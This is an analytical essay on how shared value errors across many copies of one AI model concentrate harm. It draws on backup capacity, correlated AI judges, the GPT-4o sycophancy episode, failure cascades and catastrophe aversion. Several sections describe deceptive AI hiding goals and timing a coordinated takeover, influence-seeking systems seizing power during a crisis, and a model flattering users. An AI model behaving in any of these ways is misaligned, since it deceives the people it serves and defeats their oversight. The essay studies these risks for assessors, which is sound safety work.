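A backup that makes none of the main system's mistakes can still fail if it has too little capacity. Suppose the landlord's staff can correct 50 errors a week, and each error causes one unit of harm unless someone corrects it within a week. Independent instances make about ten errors a year, so the staff prevent practically all of the harm. If all 1,000 instances err in one afternoon, the staff correct 50 errors in time and the other 950 cause harm. In the all-or-none population this happens in 1% of years, so the staff reduce the expected harm only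 from 10 units a year to 9.5.

The average workload is the same in both populations, so it is a poor guide to how many staff the landlord needs. Correcting all 1,000 errors in time would take a team twenty times as large, and that team would have nothing to correct in 99 years out of 100. Staff must also check requests that turn out to be fine, because they cannot tell which are errors without looking. An assessor can test capacity by sending the team 1,000 cases in an afternoon and counting how many it handles in time.

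A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused this kind of overload. At one point, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

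This was an operational failure, not a value error. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time, one event caused many cars to send requests at once. Waymo does not give the number of requests, stalled cars or staff, so its account cannot show how much capacity would have been enough.

Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars more information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. This makes sense if the cars' judgment is usually sound, but if they shared a value error, the same change would remove a check on the decisions that need one. Pausing the whole fleet avoids the capacity problem because one instruction can reach every car, but it also stops the service. Stopping a service that a landlord uses to arrange tenants' heating repairs in January would itself cause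 harm.

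## Checking whether anyone would notice and object

Unlike a backup, which acts when the main system fails, an adviser can only object, and the objection may be ignored. Suppose the landlord is considering a rule that closes any repair request whose tenant has not answered a message within two days. Tenants who are ill or away would lose their repairs. The landlord asks five AI advisers whether to adopt the rule. A single objection would give the landlord a reason to reconsider. But if all five advisers run on one value model that treats closing requests as the goal, they may all approve, and the landlord will take their agreement as evidence that the rule is sound.

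### What five approvals are worth

Suppose nine in ten of the landlord's plans are good, so the odds that a new plan is good start at 9 to 1. Each adviser approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. An approval is 4.5 times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, so by Bayes' rule, one approval multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising them to 40.5 to 1. That leaves a 2.4% chance that the plan is bad.

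If the five advisers judge independently, each further approval multiplies the odds again, to 9 × 4.5⁵, or about 16,600 to 1, and the chance that the plan is bad falls to about 0.006%. If the advisers are copies that always reach the same judgement, the first approval guarantees the other four, so they add no evidence. The chance that the plan is bad then stays at 2.4%, about 400 times as high as with independent advisers.

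Copies either all approve or all object, so the landlord also cannot tell a doubtful plan from a safe one by counting votes. With independent advisers, the count is informative. An objection is eight times as likely for a bad plan as for a good one (80% compared with 10%), so it divides the odds that the plan is good by eight. The chance that the plan is bad is 0.2% after one objection among five advisers, 7% after two, and 74% after three.

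If the landlord dropped any plan that drew two or more objections, independent advisers would let through 0.7% of bad plans but would also block about 8% of good ones. Copies would let through 20% of bad plans, no matter how many objections the landlord required.

Real advisers fall between these extremes. Suppose all the advisers share a value error that makes them approve the same 1% of bad plans. They judge all other plans independently, and each still approves 20% of bad plans overall. If five advisers approve a plan, there is a 0.19% chance that it is bad, about 30 times the chance if they were fully independent.

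Consulting many more advisers would make unanimous approval less reassuring. Each adviser objects to 10% of good plans, so a good plan has only a 0.5% chance of unanimous approval from a panel of 50, while a plan that appeals to the shared error is certain to get it. If all 50 approved, there would be an 18% chance that the plan is bad. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations. The calculation supports this advice where advisers sometimes object to good plans, but it would not apply to a plan so plainly good that nobody would ever object.

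### Majority votes when errors are shared

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a mathematical form to the idea that many judgements are better than one. He considered a jury that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If the jurors err independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more reliable than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of 11 is right 92% of the time.

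The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people can vote in secret, never speak to each other, and still not vote independently, because they may have heard the same witnesses or learned the same way of thinking about a problem. Similarly, AI advisers that never exchange messages can share training. Letting the advisers talk to each other may not help much, because members of a group who already reason alike have little to learn from each other.

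*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) describes a 1992 proof by Krishna Ladha that Condorcet's result still holds if the average correlation between votes stays below a certain bound. The bound gets lower as the jury grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves a more general version, in which a large electorate almost certainly finds the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number grows. Copies of one model do not meet this condition, because adding more copies does not change the average covariance.

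*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. A shared value model could limit a panel of AI advisers in the same way. Suppose the advisers' shared values point the right way on 90% of plans, and each adviser judges those plans correctly 75% of the time. On the other 10%, the values point the wrong way, and each adviser judges correctly only 25% of the time. Each adviser is then right 70% of the time overall, with an error correlation of about 0.11 between advisers. A majority of a panel of 11 is right 87% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%. On the plans where the shared values mislead, the majority of the 11 is right only 3%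 of the time.

Accuracy and correlation do not determine how often the majority is right, just as the average and correlation did not determine the worst years. A very large panel with the same 70% accuracy and the same correlation could be right from 64% to 100% of the time. If the advisers' accuracy were 55% on half of the plans and 85% on the rest, the majority would always be right, because most advisers would be right in both cases. If accuracy were just under 50% on 36% of plans and about 81% on the others, the majority would be wrong on all of that 36%. Kaniovski proved a related result for two ways of filling in the information that pairwise correlations leave out. Positive correlation makes a competent jury less reliable under one method and can make no difference under the other.

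Jury theorems also assume that the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. This assumption is controversial for questions of value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not require objective moral truths. It is enough to have a standard agreed beforehand, such as a housing policy that no request may be closed while a flat has no heating. Without any such standard, a split vote shows that people disagree but not that anyone has made a mistake.

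### What agreement between AI judges reveals

Tests of AI panels confirm that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used models from seven families to decide whether one statement followed from another. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Disagreement was still a useful signal, because the majority was wrong on 37% of the items that divided the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

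On three tasks of this kind, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, while ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. The human figure is rougher because it comes from pooled answers rather than from individuals tracked across all the items. The majority answer of 100 people also served as the correct one, which probably favors the human panels. The models' errors were just as correlated when they chose the better of two responses, a task closer to values. On that task, the nine were worth about two independent judges, and the panel was right 93% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

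This can mislead a developer who uses a panel to decide whether a new model is better than the old one. Hossain and colleagues analysed the votes of ten AI judges in two ways, first treating every vote as separate evidence and then counting each question only once. In up to 28% of comparisons, counting every vote produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each question counted once.

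The amount of visible disagreement can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to simulate a group of judges failing together because of a common bias. The correlation between votes across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. An assessor therefore needs some cases with trusted answers to see which judges fail together and on what.

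Consulting different models can still help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that, on reasoning problems, combining models improves accuracy to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated. It also defines a "shared-error floor", the chance that all the models agree on the same wrong answer. No method that relies only on agreement can detect those errors, and changing the type of judge may not remove them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge, though the data could not show why. Neither result is about judging values.

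### Would small failures come first?

Even if no adviser objects, a small failure might alert people before a large one. Evan Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very similar. He doubted that such warnings would come if the systems were deceptive, meaning that they hid a goal their developers did not intend. A deceptive system that is unsure of its strength would normally wait. But it might act too early and fail visibly if it expected its developers to replace it, or expected a rival with different goals to act first. Hubinger argued that these pressures are much weaker when all the systems have the same wrong goal, because a replacement or rival would probably pursue that goal too. The systems could wait for the best moment and then act together, and people might be unable to recover.

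Rohin Shah replied with a list of warnings that could still occur:

- A system too limited to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that more capable systems built the same way would deceive people.
- A misaligned system attempts a deception and bungles it.
- A capable misaligned system that is about to lose its place tries a plan it knows will probably fail.
- A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned.
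- Another AI system demonstrates it.

Shah thought that similarity between systems made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger answered that it also made bungled deceptions and desperate plans less likely, because a coordinated attempt is harder to get wrong and being replaced threatens a system's goal less when other systems share it. They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Hubinger meant real-world harm from a system in use, while Shah would include a laboratory finding if it could persuade experts.

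Another participant compared the systems to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown gradually. Shah accepted that a successful attempt to take over the world might come without a failed one first, but he still expected smaller deceptions, since people constantly deceive each other without seizing power. He gave rough probabilities for four levels of warning, assuming that AI abilities grow without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems can do that much damage. He gave 95% to minor deceptions, such as a cleaning robot that hides dust under a rug, 90% to acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement, 60% to major damage, and 20% to a failed takeover. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the two sides disagreed less about catastrophic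 attempts than about lesser ones.

Hubinger's argument depends on systems that hide their goal and choose when to act, but a value error need not involve either. The landlord's system openly closes requests too early whenever a suitable case arises. For such errors, whether small failures precede a large one depends on how the errors are distributed. If the yearly error rate follows the beta distribution used earlier, there are about twelve years with between one and 100 errors for every year with more than 100. The all-or-none population has no partial failures. In the population with one rare shared fault, the errors of ordinary years have other causes, so people who investigated them would learn nothing about the fault.

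### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update introduced a shared value error by making the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This was a value error rather than a factual mistake, because training had led the model to put people's immediate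 approval ahead of their interests.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' vague concerns, and it released the update.

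The user trial was a poor check on this flaw. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and similar ratings had probably helped to cause the problem. People who reward flattery during training are likely to reward it again during a trial, so the trial resembled a reviewer that shares the system's value error. The testers had formed their opinion differently, so their doubts were more informative than another favourable score. With the landlord's figures, two independent approvals and one objection leave a 4% chance that a plan is bad. If the two approvals share all their errors, they count as one and the chance is 16%.

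Some people inside the company objected, but they did not change the decision, which OpenAI later called wrong. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. An assessor therefore needs to know who hears the objections and whether that person can stop the release, as well as how many reviewers object.

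OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, though its earlier review had been less careful. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company reduced the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

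Having one model everywhere probably helped, because people across the world encountered the same fault at the same time, so their complaints pointed to a single cause and one correction could reach all of them. They could also compare the model with the version they had used a week earlier. If ChatGPT had been equally sycophantic from the start, many people might have thought this was its normal manner. But restoring the old version could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed, and OpenAI's two accounts give no estimate of how many people followed it.

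### A fault that users would not notice

Sycophancy was easy to notice because it could appear in almost any conversation. A narrower flaw might have passed the same review and stayed in use far longer. Suppose the update had made ChatGPT too ready to agree when people wanted to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and that this affected one weekly user in 10,000. A week's trial with 10,000 people would have included about one such case, and that person might well have welcomed the answer and given it a thumbs-up. After release, the flaw would have affected about 50,000 people a week. The total would have been about 21,000 if OpenAI had begun to correct it after three days, and 1.3 million if discovery had taken six months.

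OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations will not catch everything and that real use helps it find subtler problems. This works best when the people using a system can see the harm. Someone who stops a medicine after talking to an AI system may not connect a later illness with that conversation. In other cases, the harm falls on someone who never uses the system. For example, a landlord who sees only that the list of open repairs is shrinking may rate the system highly even though the tenants are cold.

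An assessor can test for this before release by training a separate copy of the model to have a known, narrow value error and sending it through the normal review without telling the reviewers. The assessor then records whether anyone objects, how long that takes and whether the objection stops the release. Some unaltered models should go through the same review, because reviewers who object to everything would also pass the test. Repeating the test with weaker versions of the error would show how subtle an error must be for nobody to object.

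## Checking whether simultaneous errors set off further failures

If the landlord's system wrongly closes a request about a leaking pipe, the water may reach a fuse box and cut the power to the lift. Such knock-on failures happen outside the system that made the error. They can make a bad year much worse, but they do not by themselves make correlated errors more harmful on average than independent ones.

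Suppose each failure directly causes an average of 0.5 further failures in other systems (the knock-on rate), and each further failure does one unit of harm. Ten errors then lead to five further failures, those five lead to 2.5 more, and so on, with the total approaching 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. In the all-or-none population, 1,000 errors lead to a total of 2,000 failures in 1% of years, which also averages 20 a year. Correlation lowers the average if there are too few other systems to fail. With only 500 of them, a bad year has at most 1,500 failures, or 15 a year on average.

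Nagaraj and Lee proved a similar result for a fleet in which each AI agent's harm includes a fixed fraction of the other agents' average harm. A fraction of 0.5 doubles both the expected loss and the expected shortfall. In a very large fleet with no common shock, the spillover raises the average loss but adds no tail risk, because individual accidents average out.

Correlation raises expected harm when the knock-on rate rises with the number of systems failing at once. Suppose the rate is 0.5 in ordinary years but 0.9 when all 1,000 instances err, because the people who would normally contain the damage are busy. Each error in the bad year then leads to ten failures in total instead of two. Expected harm rises to 100 units a year in the all-or-none population but stays at 20 for independent instances, because harm is now convex, growing faster than the number of simultaneous errors. Raising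 the rate from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the 100 to 200.

If agents pass on more harm under stress, tail risk can arise even among agents that share no model. Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents that passed on 10% of the others' average harm in ordinary periods and 60% in the 3% of periods with stress. The expected loss was 0.17 units per agent, but the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of periods was 0.29. They call it a conjecture that agents rely on each other more under stress. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. Models instructed to maximise profit were more likely to follow the crowd, but the experiment did not test them under stress.

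### Surroundings that can absorb 50 errors

Most surroundings can absorb some errors without further failures. Suppose contractors, neighbours and emergency services can handle up to 50 errors at once, so that each causes only one unit of harm. Above 50, failures spread and add 5,000 units. If the instances err independently, the chance of more than 50 errors in a whole year, let alone at once, is less than one in a billion billion. If all the instances err together or not at all, the chance is 1% a year.

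The table gives the results for the four populations compared earlier, assuming that all of a year's errors happen at once. It also shows what changes if the surroundings can absorb 500 errors.

| | Independent (r = 0) | One shared fault (r = 0.1) | Beta-distributed rate (r = 0.1) | All or none (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 50 errors | Practically zero | 0.1% | About 6% | 1% |
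| Expected harm if spread starts above 50 | 10 | 15 | About 310 | 60 |
| Chance of more than 500 errors | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.005% | 1% |
| Expected harm if spread starts above 500 | 10 | 15 | About 10 | 60 |

The beta population is by far the worst if failures start to spread above 50 errors, because it has many moderately bad years. If they start to spread only above 500, the beta population is almost as safe as the independent one. Before ranking populations by their correlation, an assessor therefore needs to estimate how many errors the surroundings can absorb.

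Economists have found similar thresholds in models of banks that lend to each other. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that links between banks make the system safer while shocks are small, because many creditors share each loss and can cover it from spare cash. Once the size or number of shocks passes a threshold, the spare cash runs out and the same links spread the failure. A system in which groups of banks have few claims on each other is then safer.

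Landlords who share repair crews face the same trade-off. Suppose ten landlords can each handle five urgent repairs a day. If one has 30, the others can lend their crews and nobody waits. If one has 300, sharing the crews makes the other nine landlords' tenants wait too. Someone who had seen only small incidents would think the arrangement was safe and wouldn't know how it handles a large one.

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes a Microsoft outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 to a hidden Windows defect, a surge of traffic as the Teams messaging service switched to backup systems, and gateway capacity that was offline. The outage lasted about 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories, including hospitals and railways. It was a technical failure rather than a value error, but it shows how switching to backups can add load when there is little spare capacity.

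### When one failure is enough

A chain of failures dies out if each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average. If this knock-on rate is above one, the chain may continue indefinitely, as *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) explains in a study of overloads in connected networks such as power grids.

Nagaraj and Lee apply this rule to a large fleet of AI agents with random links between them. The knock-on rate, R, is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses a link. When R is above one, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet, where

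S = 1 − e^(−RS)

An agent escapes a large outbreak only if no failing neighbour passes the failure on to it. On average, RS neighbours would pass it on, and the chance that none does is e^(−RS). The share of the fleet that fails, S, therefore equals 1 − e^(−RS), which is 31% when R is 1.2, 64% when R is 1.6 and 80% when R is 2. In this model, S is also the chance that a single starting failure grows into a large outbreak.

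If R is always above one, correlation makes outbreaks rarer. For example, if the 1,000 instances belong to a much larger network in which R is 1.2, each error has a 31% chance of starting a large outbreak. Independent instances would start at least one in about 96% of years, while the all-or-none population would do so in only 1%. Correlation is most dangerous where R is normally below one and rises above it when many systems fail together.

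Sharing a model can also raise the knock-on rate, R. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model share blind spots, so they are less able to correct one another's mistakes. Suppose each agent sends its work to four others. If they run on different models and accept a mistaken instruction 20% of the time, R is 0.8 and the mistake dies out. If they share the sender's values and accept it 30% of the time, R is 1.2 and the mistake can spread.

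AI agents often pass errors on to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests of six frameworks in which several agents work on a task together. The researchers planted one error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work and counted how many agents adopted it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some that included a reviewer agent. The planted errors were task errors, and placing them in the instructions gave them more authority than an ordinary mistake would have.

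Agents can also spread a failure by persuasion, without any technical fault. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical links alone give a knock-on rate of 0.8, and requests between agents add 0.4. An operator who checked only the technical links would think the fleet was safe, but the combined rate of 1.2 is enough for a large outbreak. The rates can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the failure by both routes. Shared values could make persuasion easier, because a request that seems reasonable to one copy will probably seem reasonable to the others.

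Dividing a fleet into isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place. When R is 2, splitting the fleet into 16 groups cuts the largest outbreak from 80% of the fleet to 5%. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an attacker who can start an outbreak in every group at once can still reach 80% of the fleet. A shared value error could do the same without an attacker, since every group already contains the flaw.

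Records of past failures may not reveal the knock-on rate, because failures with a common cause can follow the same pattern as failures that set each other off. One Thursday in September 2026, reports of faults at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all peaked within about 80 minutes, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*. The timing fits either a failure in shared infrastructure or users of one service overloading the others when they switched. Nagaraj and Lee suggest changing which agents can contact each other and checking whether failures still coincide. Any estimate may also go out of date, because coding agents can create new connections as they work, as *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) points out.

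### Spread compared with repair

A failure can cause others only until someone repairs it, so the knock-on rate depends on repair time. If an unrepaired failure causes another every ten days on average, the knock-on rate is 0.5 when repairs take five days and 1.5 when they take fifteen.

Repairs also take longer when many failures coincide. *Extracting resilience metrics from distribution utility data using outage and restore process* (2020) treats a large power cut as two simultaneous processes, components failing and crews restoring them. The number of components out of service at any moment is the failures so far minus the restorations so far. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) adds that restoration depends heavily on how many outages overlap, because repair crews are limited.

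A fixed repair capacity is enough to create the threshold of 50 used above. Suppose crews can repair five failures a day, and each unrepaired failure still causes another every ten days. A backlog of 40 produces four new failures a day, so it shrinks, while a backlog of 60 produces six and grows. If all 1,000 instances err in one afternoon, they cause about 100 further failures on the first day, and the backlog reaches nearly 2,000 within a week.

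If the same 1,000 errors were spread evenly over a year, there would be fewer than three a day, and the crews could keep up. An assessor therefore needs to know how many errors can occur within the time it takes to repair them. Replacing the shared model stops new errors in every copy, but the crews still face the backlog of flooded flats and stopped lifts, which keeps growing if it is above 50.

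According to Nagaraj and Lee's analysis of automated safeguards, detecting a problem and reacting to it must take less time than the system takes to drift out of its safe range. An assessor can compare these times in a drill by introducing a harmless fault and recording how far it spreads before anyone stops it.

### AI traders in a simulated market

AI systems that act on the same environment can also affect each other without exchanging messages. In the market Ross and colleagues simulated, the traders' orders moved a price that every trader saw in the next round.

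Before running the market, the researchers tested whether different models behave alike. Seven language models decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios, which differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five answers per model for each scenario and removed the part of each model's decisions that the price gap explained. They then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was stronger in more capable pairs, and sharing a developer made no detectable difference.

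This correlation limits how much combining models can help, just as it limits how much extra copies add to a test. A single model's remainders had a variance of 0.021. Ross and colleagues estimated that averaging over more models cannot bring the variance below 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48. Averaging over seven models would already reduce the variance to about 0.012, so adding a thousand more would hardly help.

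Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainders are not necessarily errors. A trader may have good reasons to respond to a price trend, and sensible responses that the models share also raise the correlation. Averaging five answers removes some of the random variation, so single answers would probably be less correlated. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide weaker evidence for the effect of capability than 21 independent comparisons would.

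Agreement among the AI traders helped at first. With accurate information, they corrected the price together and kept it closer to the true value than random traders did. When all the traders were AI, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an asset worth between 90 and 120. The models that traded most aggressively on mispricing had the smallest gaps.

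The misleading comments described earlier reversed this result, raising the average gap to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Suppose the true value has just risen from 100 to 120 while the price is still near 100. The AI traders should buy, but they adjust for the supposed overstatement of 25–30%, put the value below 100, and sell. Each additional AI trader added pressure in the wrong direction.

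This is only indirect evidence about value errors, since the traders were wrong about a fact. The comments also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow planted instructions. It is weak evidence of knock-on failures because every trader received the misleading comments directly, and none had to pick up the error from another trader. The experiment used three runs per condition and covered only one asset, and trading did not affect that asset's true value. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern would hold in other fields.

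They describe an untested case closer to value errors, in which hospitals use AI to maximise payments and insurers use AI to minimise them. If the hospitals' systems learn to exploit ambiguous billing rules, the insurers' systems may learn to reject more claims, and each side's conduct can worsen the other's.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which AI predictions influence the prices that later AI systems learn from. Their equivalent of the knock-on rate rises with the share of institutions using AI, the correlation between the systems' signals, and the strength of this feedback. They put the rate between 0.15 and 0.35, which would increase losses in extreme events by 18% to 54%. Without the feedback, correlated signals make prices more volatile but do not amplify losses.

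In the model, therefore, correlation can also raise average harm by increasing the knock-on rate. The estimate is much less certain than the mechanism. Meng and Chen infer the use of AI partly from how alike institutions' investments have become, and the strength of the feedback from how long prices stay away from assets' estimated value. Both the similarity and the lasting price gaps could have other causes.

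### Losses that nobody can make good

The calculations so far assume that life returns to normal after a bad year. If failures in the all-or-none population are recoverable, a century contains on average 99 good years and one bad one. If they are permanent, the chance of getting through a century without one is only 37%, and the expected number of good years falls to 63. Even if only one bad year in ten caused permanent loss, the chance of such a loss within a century would be about 10%.

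Independent instances would practically never cause such a loss if it required more than 50 simultaneous errors. Correlation can therefore turn a negligible chance of permanent failure into a substantial one. Figures for a single year don't show this because they leave out the years lost afterwards.

Going back to human judgment can become harder even when nothing has been destroyed. In Meng and Chen's model, people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to judge for themselves, so going back is harder than adopting AI was. A landlord who has used the system for ten years may no longer employ anyone who knows the plumbers. An assessor can test this by having staff run the service without AI for a week, though a week may not expose the loss of skills they rarely need.

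Some individual acts are also irreversible, such as a payment that no bank can recall. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept such an act, and from this they show that monitoring cannot make it less likely if it reacts only afterward. But where a person must approve a payment before it is sent, review can still prevent it, provided the reviewer does not share the error.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

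Paul Christiano described an irreversible cascade of this kind in 2019. He imagined a society that relies on AI to run businesses, law enforcement and the armed forces. Some of the systems have learned to seek influence, because behaving well during training was a good way to get it. While people can still remove systems that misbehave, these systems gain the most influence by being useful and appearing harmless. Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to keep behaving well.

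Christiano thought the failure would probably begin when society was already vulnerable, for example during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock makes a few systems misbehave. This puts other systems in conditions less like those in their training, so they fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. As the crisis grows, each failure causes more failures than the last. Afterwards, people still face powerful systems that they probably cannot remove. Christiano thought failure would look something like this if it came, but his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

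Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to world leaders, who could cause an irrecoverable disaster if they all launched coups at once. That does not make the disaster likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate and hold each other to the plan.

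Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might still be the faster or surer route to influence. The systems might expect that if they waited, people would take back power from them. In a crisis, they might seize resources, or people might hand them more power, hoping to restore order. Strong coordination might not be necessary either. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without a binding agreement to act together.

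Ngo answered that much depends on whether the systems that would benefit from a catastrophe could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Shared values would weaken his original objection, since systems pursuing the same outcome have less reason to restrain each other. The objection also assumes that the systems can foresee a collapse and care about its effects on them, but the landlord's system could keep closing requests during a flood without doing either.

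A later comment criticised the scenario for omitting what the failing systems would do and what would make the damage irrecoverable. Irrecoverable damage might require control of the armed forces, or control of basic infrastructure might be enough. An assessor can make part of this question concrete by listing the services needed to restore all the others, such as electricity, communications and payments. The assessor then finds out which AI models each service depends on and whether people could restart it without them.

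## Deciding how much the worst cases count and what to change

There are two separate reasons to fear a year with 1,000 errors. Each error may do more harm when many happen at once, for example because the repair crews run out. Or the total harm may be the same as if the errors were spread out, but the evaluator may think it worse for the harm to arrive all at once. Economists call this second attitude catastrophe aversion, which means preferring the option whose losses are less concentrated in one event when expected losses are equal. Two people who differ in this attitude can agree on every figure in an assessment and still disagree about whether to deploy the system.

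A thought experiment can tell the two reasons apart. Suppose one system leaves 1,000 flats cold in a single January, while another leaves ten flats cold in each of 100 Januaries. Every tenant is cold for the same time and receives the same compensation, and no other harm follows. Someone who still prefers the 100 small failures is catastrophe-averse. If they no longer have a preference, they were worried about the extra harm a large failure can cause, which should be counted in expected harm.

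Confusing the two leads to double counting. If each error beyond the fiftieth in a year does three units of harm because the crews are overloaded, the expected harm of the all-or-none population is 29 units a year instead of 10. If the assessor then triples the weight of every year with more than 50 errors because disasters overwhelm the crews, the figure rises to 87 and counts the overload twice. An extra weight for disasters needs a reason that doesn't depend on a shortage of crews.

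### Catastrophe aversion and fair shares of risk

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with a form of fairness, the preference that people face similar risks of death, other things being equal. Suppose one of a landlord's two buildings is certain to lose its heating and the other is safe. If the landlord instead gives each building an independent 50% chance of losing its heating, the risk is equal and the average number of failures is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both buildings fail.

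Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard and colleagues extended it to dependent risks. In their example, one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another has a 1 in 4 chance. If these risks are independent, both die with probability 1/8. If each person instead has a 3/8 chance of dying, the probability that both die can be anything from zero to 3/8, depending on how far the new risks overlap. This change makes the outcome more catastrophic only if the correlation between the new risks is above about −0.07. For two people, equalising the risks always makes the outcome more catastrophic if the correlation stays the same or rises.

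The landlord can therefore avoid the conflict by tossing a coin to decide which building takes the risk. Each building then has a 50% chance of losing its heating, and exactly one does. A shared AI model tends to create the conflict instead. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which narrows the gap in accident risk between good and bad drivers. But it also makes the drivers' risks more dependent on each other, because a software bug could make the system fail in every car on the same day. Similarly, a single model may treat all tenants alike but fail them all at the same time.

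The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population with an independent risk of death for everyone that also averages one death. In a population of 1,000, the independent risks would give a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. The results suggested that most people were catastrophe-averse in such choices. However, Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from psychology, behavioural economics and the decision sciences and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. An assessor therefore cannot assume that the public wants disasters to get extra weight, and even a clear majority in favour would not settle whether that weight is right.

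### The risk-neutral reply

A risk-neutral evaluator gives every unit of harm the same weight, however many other units occur with it. The best argument for this view is that avoiding catastrophes can leave each person at greater risk. Suppose each of 1,000 tenants depends on one instance and has a 1% chance a year of a cold flat. The landlord could reduce that chance to 0.9%, but only by adopting a system that fails everyone or no one. Every tenant would be safer, but a catastrophe-averse landlord might still refuse, leaving an average of one more tenant a year with a cold flat.

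A defender of catastrophe aversion could answer that the tenants also care about their neighbours, or that a mass failure would destroy their trust in the landlord. But a risk-neutral evaluator can count these further harms too. The defender would still have to show that concentration is bad even when it makes nobody worse off, which is much harder.

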